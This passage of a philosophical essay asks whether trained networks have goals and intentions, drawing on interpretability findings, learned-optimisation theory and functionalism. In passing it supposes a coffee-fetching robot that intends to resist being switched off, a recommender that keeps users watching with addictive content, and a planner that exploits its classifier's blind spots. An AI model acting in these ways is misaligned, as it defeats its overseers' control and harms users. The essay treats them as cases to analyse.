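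A thermostat passes three of the tests. Its setting stands for a temperature, turning the dial changes what the heating does, and the setting stays the same while the room is cold. But it fails the test of flexible means, because if the boiler breaks down, it keeps sending the same signal instead of warming the room another way.

The thermostat also shows why control over behaviour cannot distinguish a goal from a belief. Both its setting and its temperature reading control the heating, so holding ice against the sensor turns the heating on just as turning up the dial does. The two states differ in their direction of fit, since the room's temperature changes the reading but not the setting.

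Systems can pass these tests to different degrees. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, part of a longer report on scheming, Carlsmith uses "sphex-ish" to describe a system that seems to pursue a goal but relies on brittle heuristics, which stop serving the goal when circumstances change a little. The term comes from a wasp said to repeat its routine however often someone interrupts it. Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle, because they can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task but also reach into the cookie jar without having decided to. He thinks AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, is plausibly goal-directed to some extent but still quite brittle.

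A state could pass all four tests and still lack much of what we mean by wanting something. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) similarly warns that a program might link simplified versions of belief, expectation and surprise, but it would be premature to say it has beliefs in the everyday sense, because everyday beliefs also vary in conviction and affect mood.

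### What intention adds

People often have conflicting goals. Someone may want both to eat cake and to lose weight, but once she intends to eat the cake, she has decided which goal to act on. According to the *Primer*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) defined intention as "choice with commitment".

Commitment rules out conflicting plans, so the traveller who intends to be in Leeds stops considering invitations in London. It also makes an intention stable, so she doesn't reopen the question without a reason. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that this stability is useful in practice, because reconsidering one intention in a plan may mean revising the whole plan, which can take too much computation when time is short. But the traveller isn't committed to everything she expects to happen. She may know that driving to Leeds will wear down her tyres without intending to wear them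 down.

A network could therefore have a state that passes all four tests and still have no intentions. It might have several such states that steer its behaviour in different directions, and no mechanism that settles on one and excludes the others.

### A goal in a text file

Some AI systems have a goal in almost exactly Fodor's sense, because a programmer put it there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software that stores observations, plans and goals as English sentences. Park and colleagues (2023) placed several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software passed this goal to the language model together with important memories, and the model wrote a plan for the day. The agent visited every resident to invite them, asked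 what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the stored sentence to be the best candidate for the agent's desire. It literally describes an outcome, and it remains stored. The agents could also revise their plans during the day in response to events. Since the software uses the sentence in planning, replacing the party with a chess tournament in it should produce a different series of conversations.

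This shows that a machine can meet the requirement, at least roughly. But people wrote both the sentence and the software that uses it. The dispute about trained networks is whether gradient descent produces anything comparable without anyone writing it in.

### Representations without clear desires

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. A state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and have arisen through some process of selection.

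Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that take a network's internal state as input. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This is weak evidence on its own, because a probe that had learned the rules might have computed the board from a record of the moves. So Li and colleagues also changed the internal state to correspond to a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

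This is good evidence of content and control, but the state resembles a belief more than a goal. It represents the current board, and nothing in the experiment points to a state that represents a desired board. The evidence about reasoning is also more mixed than the evidence about information. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a patchwork of heuristics seems to contribute to Othello-GPT's predictions, and that Vafa and colleagues (2024) found less coherent internal models in some networks that did well on existing tests.

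They are much more tentative about whether language models have the dispositions to act that desires require. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which divide a task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They seem to be adapting their methods to reach a goal. Weaker evidence comes from an experiment, also cited, in which GPT-3 played games about dividing money and tended to make higher offers after it had played the recipient. This shows that earlier parts of a conversation affect later choices, but not that the model was carrying out a plan.

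On the other side, they mention that users set the agents' goals, that agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that training with human feedback may produce only a patchwork of tendencies. The point about users is not very persuasive, since an employee can have the goal of finishing the tasks her boss gives her. The lack of memory depends partly on the surrounding software, as Smallville shows.

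Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one end by different means. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess wants to win without caring about a poem it wrote in an earlier conversation. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the different outputs.

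The second reply is difficult to test from behaviour, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. Representationalists can also look for an internal state that represents the user's approval and that, when altered, changes the answers in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier for representationalists. Researchers can examine everything inside a language model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim that anyone has found such a state, and they leave the question of desires open.

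### Williams on intention-like states

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks specifically about intentions. He explained the five features he looks for in an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* Intentions direct behaviour rather than describe the world. They can concern the next second or the next decade, and can be as specific as a dance step or as abstract as getting a well-paid job. They also involve commitment and shape further planning.

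Williams compares two kinds of internal state with this list. The first is a function vector, which Todd and colleagues identified by studying how models continue a pattern. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model should answer "down". Todd and colleagues found an internal state that is important for producing opposites, and other states for tasks such as translating into Spanish. When they inserted the state for opposites while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

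The other candidate comes from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line. The state affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and when the researchers suppressed it, Claude became unlikely to end the line with "rabbit".

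Williams finds a fairly strong case that these states vary in how abstract they are and how far ahead they reach and, with some reservations, that they take part in planning. He is less sure that they have the function of directing behaviour. They do cause the model to write certain things, but philosophers often use "function" in a stronger sense. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals came to have hearts. In the first stage of training, a language model only predicts the next word of existing texts and doesn't write anything. A state that later steers its writing might therefore be a side effect of something useful for prediction.

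Williams thinks both candidates fall furthest short on commitment. According to the abstract of his paper on the philosophers' site PhilPeople, the overall result is mixed, because language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects, perhaps surprisingly many, but differ from human intentions in important ways.

The "rabbit" state does well on content and control, and it lasts for about a line. It is less clear whether it passes the test of flexible means. An experimenter could check by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether Claude still ends the line with "rabbit". They could test commitment by checking whether the state suppresses rival rhymes such as "habit" and persists through a small distraction.

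*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes this way of identifying mental states, in which a researcher finds an internal state, compares what it does with what beliefs, desires and intentions do, and classifies it accordingly. It argues that "ecological worries" undermine the method even in standard cases. Such worries are usually about whether results from artificial conditions hold in normal ones. For example, inserting a function vector by hand shows what the state can make a model do, but not how much it does in ordinary use.

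### Inner optimisers and the goal slot

Alignment researchers often mean something more specific by an internal goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". If gradient descent produces such a network, the training process and the finished network are both optimisers, and the network searches for options that score well on its own objective. That objective and the loss might favour the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, as the goals of going right and getting the coin do in CoinRun.

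The view that goals are internal states that steer behaviour usually comes with the idea of a "goal slot", a part of the system that holds its goals. Carlsmith contrasts this slot with a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's model of the world, its ability to work out means to an end, and its other skills. In a clean system, the slot and the engine are separate. In a messy system, the apparent goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where goals end and beliefs or skills begin.

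Carlsmith illustrates messiness with two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but loves doing this kind of work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals, however hard he tries. Replacing one goal with another would not be enough to turn someone like Bob into someone like Fred.

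Carlsmith calls it "a very open question" whether trained networks are cleanly goal-directed. He lists confusions about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how the whole alignment debate might be substantially misguided.

Belrose and Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a separate slot for goals is inefficient because it keeps a network from specialising. Carlsmith's own example of a trader supports this. A trader with well-trained instincts for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market.

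Wentworth's point about evolution is a good answer to the claim that training a whole network rules out modules. But a heart is a module without being a goal, so we would need a further reason to expect a network's goal to have its own module.

How much more a network must learn to have a goal slot also depends on how varied its tasks are. A network that only plays CoinRun gains nothing from being easy to redirect. A language model receives a different task with almost every prompt, so it needs a wide range of abilities anyway, and a state that indicates the current task adds little to what it must learn. Carlsmith likewise considers the demand for general-purpose systems one of the strongest reasons to expect less brittle ones. Function vectors look like small goal slots, since changing the vector makes the same model give a word's opposite instead of its Spanish translation. But the prompt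 fills the slot, so function vectors are not evidence that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also object that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not have that objective as its goal. They imagine a program that plans operations for a hospital. A language model writes N possible plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The program searches through options and scores them on an explicit objective, so it fits the definition of an optimiser.

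With N = 1, the classifier makes no difference and the hospital gets whatever plan the language model writes. With more plans, and assuming that no two get the same score, the effect of the classifier is:

probability of choosing a plan = N × probability that the language model writes it × (share of plans with a worse score)^(N − 1)

With N = 5, a plan that scores better than 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely as without the classifier, and a plan with a median score becomes about 0.3 times as likely. The language model's tendencies still largely determine what the hospital does. This is why Belrose and Pope compare the inner objective to a Bayesian update, in which new evidence shifts existing probabilities.

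To see the effect of increasing N, suppose that 999 in 1,000 plans are ordinary operations, with estimated risks spread evenly between 1% and 5%. The other plan is to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and the classifier estimates its risk at 0.1%. With N = 5, the cleaning plan appears about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise the program chooses the ordinary plan with the lowest estimated risk, which averages about 1.7%, compared with 3% for all ordinary plans. With N = 10,000, at least one cleaning plan appears more than 99.99% of the time, and the program chooses it.

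"Minimise lawsuits" is a poor description of the program whether N is small or large. When N is small, the program plans operations much as the language model would, with a preference for caution. When N is large, it finds plans that the classifier misjudges. A hospital that never performed the operations its patients needed might well face more lawsuits, but the classifier learned from records of real operations and has no examples of this. Belrose and Pope add that a larger N would not lead to plans for blackmailing the administrator or hacking the server that runs the classifier, because such plans lack the simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the old records.

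The four tests lead to the same conclusion. The classifier has control, since replacing it with one that estimated costs would change the program's choices. But outside familiar cases its score no longer stands for the risk of a lawsuit, so its content is doubtful. The program also lacks flexible means. If the hospital banned cleaning-only plans, the program would pick the text with the next-best score, whether or not following it would keep the hospital out of court.

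The example is therefore a good objection to treating every explicit inner objective as a goal. It is a weaker objection to the view that goals are internal states, because a representationalist can agree that the planner lacks the relevant state. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that real inner optimisers would probably be less crude, but they expect the same basic dynamics from anything that uses an internal classifier's scores to select among computations.

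That generalisation is doubtful. The planner scores the text of a plan without working out what would happen if anyone followed it. A conventional chess program works out the positions its moves could lead to and scores those. If its opponent blocks an attack, it can find another way to win, and the deeper it searches, the better "it is playing to win" predicts its moves. Errors in its scoring can still make it choose bad moves, but when the search reaches checkmate, the rules of chess determine the score, which corrects many of those errors. An inner objective is a much better candidate for a goal when the system uses it to score predicted consequences, but the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* also covers systems like the planner.

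## Describing causal roles instead of intentions

Someone who knows how the hospital planner works can predict its choices without deciding whether it has the goal of avoiding lawsuits. Perhaps researchers should describe every network only in terms of how it works, replacing "the model intends X" with a claim about which inputs produce an internal state and how changing that state changes the output. For example, instead of saying that Claude intends to end its line with "rabbit", they would say that the words "grab it" produce a certain internal state, and that suppressing this state makes Claude unlikely to end the line with "rabbit".

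Some researchers already avoid mental terms. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) quote a description of a manipulative system as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and say the precise meaning of this is unclear. They also mention a study of lying by language models in which Pacchiardi and colleagues left the intention to deceive out of their definition because they thought intention was not clearly defined for such models.

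### The argument for the replacement

The case for talking about causal roles has three premises:

1. Words such as "intends" imply a unified self, awareness and a stable commitment to a plan, and nobody has shown that trained networks have these.
2. Experimenters can test a claim about a causal role by intervention.
3. The claims they have tested do all the work of predicting what the network will do.

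The conclusion is that researchers should state the causal role and drop the rest.

The first premise is more convincing for some words than for others. Holguín and Lederman's examples suggest that "trying" implies very little, since people can try to do what they neither want nor intend. "Intending", in Bratman's sense, does imply commitment, and that is where Williams found language models weakest. It is less clear that either word implies awareness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that few theories of belief or desire require conscious experience, and they find it conceivable that someone could desire to act out of duty without taking any pleasure in it. One exception is the hedonic theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Another is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which counts dispositions to have conscious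 experiences as part of belief, so a system with only the other dispositions would be a borderline believer.

The second premise is sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define their field, the study of the inner workings of networks, partly by its falsifiable explanations, which trace a process from cause to effect. They contrast these with explanations that appeal to what something is for. They also adopt three tests from Harding for whether a pattern of activity represents something. For the coin in CoinRun, the tests would be:

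- Information: the activity varies with the coin's position closely enough for a probe to work out where the coin is.
- Use: removing this information makes the policy worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: copying in the activity from a level with the coin elsewhere makes the policy move as if the coin were there.

A claim about the coin could fail any of these. Causal descriptions still involve interpretation, though. Many researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split a network's activity into separate features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who does this assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. They also point out that explanations of a network only partly explain a larger system built around it. In Smallville, for example, what an agent does depends on its stored files as well as on the language model.

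The third premise is the weakest. Someone who says that Claude intends to end the line with "rabbit" will expect it to do so even if an experimenter forces an awkward word into the middle. That expectation does not follow from the finding about suppression. It would be correct if Claude still reached "rabbit" and misleading if Claude gave up on the rhyme. The premise is true only of predictions for which someone already has evidence.

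A defender of causal-role talk can reply that the extra prediction is also about a causal role, namely that the state keeps steering the line after a disturbance. Researchers should state this as a separate hypothesis and test it. That seems right, but it means everyday psychology is useful for suggesting which hypotheses to test. The conclusion also depends on an unstated principle, that we shouldn't assert what we have no evidence for and don't need for prediction. This rule is sensible for a research paper but would be strange in ordinary life, where we say that people intend things on far less evidence than an interpretability researcher collects.

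### How a causal role defines a word

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives a method for turning causal roles into definitions. He imagines a detective telling the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. Nobody has used these three names before, but the guests understand them, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

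Lewis treats a theory as one long sentence, T, which contains new terms t₁ to tₙ alongside words that everyone already understands:

T(t₁, …, tₙ)

Replacing each new term with a variable, and stating that something fits, gives what philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

This means "there are things x₁ to xₙ of which the story is true". The new terms then name the things that fit:

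(t₁, …, tₙ) = the only x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ)

For the mind, T consists of the platitudes of everyday psychology about what causes mental states and what they cause. Lewis requires only that most of them be true. The mental words become variables, while words for stimuli, bodily movements and causes stay as they are. He admits that nobody introduced words like "pain" as parts of a new theory, but he thinks they mean what they would have meant if someone had.

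In *What is Functionalism?*, Block (1996) uses what he calls a "moronic theory", in which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". From this he gets a definition of being in pain that doesn't use the terms "pain" or "anxiety". Someone is in pain if they are in the first of two states, where sitting on a tack causes the first state, and the first state causes both the second state and saying "ouch".

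### A small theory of goals

The four goal tests can supply the platitudes for a similar definition of "goal". The theory needs a second mental word, because what someone does about a goal depends on what they believe will achieve it. Critics of behaviourism made this point against attempts to define a desire as a disposition to do whatever leads to its object, since a person may not know what leads to it. A small theory of goals and beliefs might run:

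- Content: the goal has a different setting for each of several outcomes, such as touching the coin or touching the wall, and the belief pairs each outcome with an action that usually brings it about.
- Control: the system takes the action that the belief pairs with the current setting of the goal, and changing the setting changes the action to match.
- Flexible means: the system has more than one way of bringing the outcome about, and if something blocks only the usual way, the belief pairs the outcome with another action that works.
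- Persistence: the goal keeps its setting until the outcome comes about or the belief no longer pairs it with any action.

The last clause stands in for "until the system revises the goal", since "revises" would be a third mental word. If T is the conjunction of these four sentences, with G for "the goal" and B for "the belief", the definition is:

x has the goal of bringing about O ↔ ∃G ∃B [T(G, B) and x has G set to O]

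The defining condition no longer uses the word "goal". The agent in Smallville comes close to fitting the definition, with the stored sentence about the party as G and the language model's planning as B. An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit it because it has only one way of warming the room. The original CoinRun policy doesn't fit it for getting the coin, since the policy ran past coins it could easily have reached. It is harder to say whether the policy had some G set to the right-hand end of the level, because most of the evidence comes from changing the levels.

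Lewis and Block would treat a network differently if two pairs of its states fit the theory equally well. Lewis's formula requires exactly one set of states that fits. If the detective's story were equally true of two trios, "X" would name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. Likewise, nothing in the network would count as "its goal". Block's formula doesn't require a unique fit, so the same network would have two goals. Block's formula suits networks better, and people too, since most of us have several goals at once.

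Both versions need more than a correlation between states and roles. Block describes a simple machine that announces whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. If we shout "one" twice at a bucket of water, we can label its physical condition after the first shout "odd" and after the second "even". But the bucket isn't counting, because it would not have behaved as the machine does if given different inputs. For the same reason, finding a pattern that matches the coin with a probe isn't enough to identify a state with the right role; someone also has to change the state and see what happens.

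### Intention as a reason for acting

The small theory of goals does not separate what an agent aims at from the side effects of its actions. Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that separates the two. They call an outcome intended if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, so burning it gives him 6 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were certain to receive the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10 and he would not burn it, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still burn it, so he did not intend to destroy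 the car, even if he knew it would burn.

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of causes and effects, with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes, in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities. The agent intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy for which:

expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the actual policy would have made it

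A further condition deals with mixed motives. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow several outcomes to be fixed together, but require the smallest set that satisfies the inequality, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice also receives. Means to an end count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed anyway.

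The result depends on which alternatives a researcher includes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system whose utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users like comedy, half like drama, and all of them will watch addictive content. Always showing addictive content scores 1, while always showing comedy scores 0.5 because the drama fans leave. Guaranteeing that the drama fans watch would raise the comedy policy's score to 1, so the system that shows addictive content intends them to watch. If the only alternative is instead to show all users what they like, that policy already scores 1 without any guarantee, so by the formal definition the system does not intend anyone to watch.

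### What if the coin were certain anyway?

To apply the inequality, a researcher must know the agent's utilities and how the agent represents the world. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that needs neither, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. In CoinRun, the researcher would test whether the policy still runs to the end of the level when it is certain to get the coin anyway.

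Ward and colleagues use the existing experiments to judge whether each policy intended to get the coin. They conclude that the original policy did not, or at least that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, because it kept running to the end of the level when the coin lay directly in front of it. They conclude that a policy trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin, because it stopped heading for the end when a coin appeared in front of it.

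The first conclusion is plausible, but putting a coin in front of the character does not quite guarantee that the policy gets it, since the policy can run past it. A stricter experiment would award the coin whatever the policy did. But the policy's only input is the screen, so if the game awarded the coin without showing this on the screen, even a policy that aimed to get the coin would still go to it. If a message on the screen announced the award, the policy would need to have learned what the message meant. Ward and colleagues accept that their method requires the researcher and the agent to share a causal model of the situation.

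They prove that the behavioural and formal versions agree under two assumptions. The agent has to be "robustly optimal", which means that it adopts the policy with the highest expected utility however someone changes the environment. It also has to depart from the alternative policy only when it gains something by doing so. A man who drives to the shop for milk every Friday breaks the second assumption if he still goes when he knows that a neighbour has already brought him some. It then looks as if he was never going for the milk. Gradient descent doesn't rule out a trained policy that runs to the right out of a similar habit.

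Ward and colleagues think that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, comes close enough to the ideal for the test to be useful. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. They also instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting about yellow fruit once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

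In a third case, the test gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. On either explanation, the added sentence changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. The heart attack case has the same weakness, because "an ambulance is on the way" may simply make a different answer more probable.

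The behavioural test is also easy to pass. If someone warms a room with an open fire, the thermostat switches off the heating, so by this test it seems to have intended the warmth. The thermostat's rule for turning readings into signals stays the same, but so do GPT-4's weights, and Ward and colleagues still count a different answer from GPT-4 as a different policy. They acknowledge that their definition could cover a very broad range of systems, and recommend it more strongly for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

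### The functionalist's objection

Ward and colleagues describe causes to explain what "intends" means, whereas the argument for causal-role talk was supposed to make the word unnecessary. Functionalists would say that they are right to keep the word. Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, just as a device is a carburettor because it mixes fuel and air, whatever it is made of. Lewis and the philosopher David Armstrong reached this view by analysing everyday mental words. According to *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), Armstrong conceded a good deal to behaviourism but held that mental states are inner causes of behaviour, and left it to science to find out which neural states those causes are.

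If this is right, a description of causal roles either includes all the roles that make up an intention or leaves some out, so it is not a neutral replacement for the word "intends".

Suppose that it describes them all. Then anyone who accepts the description has accepted that the model intends something. Lewis insists that this is a deduction, which nobody is free to decline:

mental state M = whatever occupies causal role R (from the meaning of the word)
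internal state N = whatever occupies causal role R (from experiments)
therefore M = N

A researcher who had established every causal role and still refused to say "intends" would be like a guest who agrees that Plum did everything X did in the detective's story but won't call him X. Defining intentions by their causal roles would not show that they are fictions. X turned out to be an ordinary person, and an intention could likewise turn out to be an ordinary pattern of activity in a network.

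If the description instead leaves out some of the causal roles, it makes a weaker claim that is compatible with the claim about intention. Suppressing a state could make "rabbit" unlikely whether or not Claude intends to write it. Similarly, a report on one state's effects only partly answers someone who asks whether a model intends to deceive them. A lack of evidence about the remaining roles is a good reason for researchers not to assert them, but it doesn't justify denying them or treating the question as meaningless.

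Most interpretability findings leave out some of these roles. It is hard to say how many are enough, because Lewis allows the nearest fit to count if it is near enough, and remarks that near fits are easy to understand but hard to analyse. He also holds that if nothing in a system comes close to fitting the platitudes as a whole, none of its states is a belief, a desire or a pain. The "rabbit" state could therefore be an intention only if Claude also had something like beliefs about which words rhyme and how to lead up to them, and if these interacted with the "rabbit" state in the right ways.

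A critic can also reject functionalism and hold that a description of every causal role would still omit something. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block considers a simple theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. He points out that a machine with artificial skin, a recorded "ouch" and two states related in this way would be easy to build and would not be in pain. This objection is much more persuasive for pain than for intention, since an intention need not feel like anything. A functionalist can answer that a better theory would exclude the machine, but it is hard to say how detailed that theory should be.

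### Too many minds or too few

Block called a theory liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists had objected that behaviourism was liberal and that identifying pain with a particular brain state was chauvinist. Block argued that functionalists, too, must commit at least one of these errors.

If a causal role is defined too loosely, very simple machines can fill it. Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel moves the machine into its second state, in which another nickel buys a Coke. We could call the first state a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist would. The small theory of goals has the same problem. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the theory's condition of flexible means,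 but if we add an electric heater that comes on when the boiler breaks down, the thermostat meets every condition, so by that definition it has both a goal and a belief.

Adding detail to the causal role excludes the thermostat, but too much detail also excludes creatures that may have minds. Block imagines Martians who watch our films and read our novels and philosophy journals, as we do theirs. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently inside, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on computation. Block thinks it would be crude to conclude that Martians have no beliefs or desires. With enough detail, even two people would not share a role. If I say "damn" when I stub my toe and you say "darn", our pains have different effects, and so do all the states connected with them.

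So it matters whether the roles come from common sense or from scientific psychology. Pautz and Stoljar's *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* reproduces a later example of Block's, Commander Data, who matches us only in the causal relations of common-sense psychology. Anyone who takes the roles from common sense, as Lewis does, has to count Data's states as beliefs and desires. Someone who takes them from scientific psychology would have to examine his internal workings, and might exclude him along with the Martians.

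Human intentions involve commitment to a plan, which is useful partly because people have little time to reconsider. Commitment might be unnecessary for a network that could work out its whole plan again at every word with little computation. If we require commitment for intention, we may be excluding the network because it lacks a human limitation. If we don't, the "rabbit" state looks much more like an intention, but so do many states that only influence what happens next.

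Block finds the same dilemma in the descriptions of inputs and outputs. If outputs must be movements of arms and legs, snakes and language models have no minds. If any inputs and outputs will do, Bolivia's economy would count as having a mind if a wealthy enough sheik manipulated it until its credits and debits had the same causal structure as his own mind. Researchers avoid both extremes by describing inputs and outputs as text for a language model and as moves for a game-playing policy. This works for each system separately, but it doesn't show what a policy's goal has in common with a person's.

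Block presents this as a burden-of-proof argument, not a refutation. As a possible solution, he suggests that a psychology covering very different creatures might need families of new concepts, such as "belieflike" and "desirelike" states. Williams's question about intention-like representations fits this suggestion.

### Listing the roles

A defender of causal-role talk can use Block's dilemma to support the original proposal. If no one knows how much of the human role a goal or an intention requires, then when a researcher says "Claude intends to write 'rabbit'", listeners have to guess which parts of the role she has tested. She can tell them by naming those parts separately. Two people can agree on everything the thermostat with an electric heater does, even if they disagree about whether it has a goal.

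For the "rabbit" state, the list might look like this:

| Role | Evidence or missing test |
|---|---|
| Content | The state is active before Claude writes the line that ends in "rabbit" |
| Control | Suppressing the state makes that ending unlikely |
| Persistence | The state also affects the words leading up to the rhyme |
| Flexible means | Open: does Claude still reach "rabbit" after an awkward word in the middle of the line? |
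| Commitment | Open: does the state suppress rival rhymes such as "habit"? |
| Awareness | No agreed test, and most theories of desire do not require it |

This is a good answer to the charge that describing causal roles either repeats the mental word or changes the subject. Even if the complete list of roles meant the same as "intends", it would show which roles lack evidence, and the single word would not. An incomplete list need not change the subject either, provided the researcher marks the missing roles as open instead of dropping them. The choice of roles does still depend on everyday psychology. Without the concept of intention, nobody would have a reason to put choosing a rhyme in advance and resisting distraction on the same list.

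Testing the roles separately can also mislead, because the definition of a goal requires the same G, together with the same B, to satisfy all four clauses. Suppose researchers found one state in a network that represents the coin, another that redirects the character when they change it, and a third that lasts until the end of the level. They could tick the rows for content, control and persistence, although no single state had passed more than one test. To support the claim that the network has the goal of getting the coin, they would have to show that changing the state that represents the coin redirects the character, and that this same state lasts until the character reaches the coin.

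## Doubts that mental words apply to networks at all

Looking for the one state that represents the coin and steers the character assumes that a network contains separate, meaningful states. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain none, and that if human minds are networks of this kind, nobody has ever had a belief. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs eliminativism about beliefs. The paper defends only the conditional claim, and Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether human minds work this way.

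### Sixteen sentences in one network

Their argument starts from folk psychology's assumption that beliefs and desires are separate from one another, that each has a meaning, and that each can have effects of its own. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. We assume it is possible that only one of these desires moved her this morning, even if the other would have been enough.

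Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. If each unit connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had only 73 adjustable numbers. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

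"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" describes a small network trained to judge whether sentences are true. No single part of the network stores "Dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects the answers to many sentences. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a part when the network judged a sentence about cats.

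They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second held the extra sentence. If each sentence had its own entry, as in a list, the second network would have been the first with an entry added. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because two networks trained on the same sentences from different random starting weights would usually differ in many places too. But that variation supports a further point in the paper, that all the networks that "believe that dogs have fur" may have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of weights and units, so the phrase would not pick out a natural kind of system.

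Beliefs could exist even if folk psychology is a bad theory. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus still thought they existed. By contrast, physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, but now think no such fluid exists. If the networks are correct models of the mind, Ramsey and colleagues expect beliefs to be rejected as caloric was, because nothing in the networks is enough like a belief. They admit that what counts as "enough like" is a judgment call.

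The paper is about beliefs, but its authors say the argument extends to desires and other such attitudes. The argument would therefore rule out literally attributing goals to networks of this kind, and to people as well if brains store information in the same way.

### What later experiments have isolated

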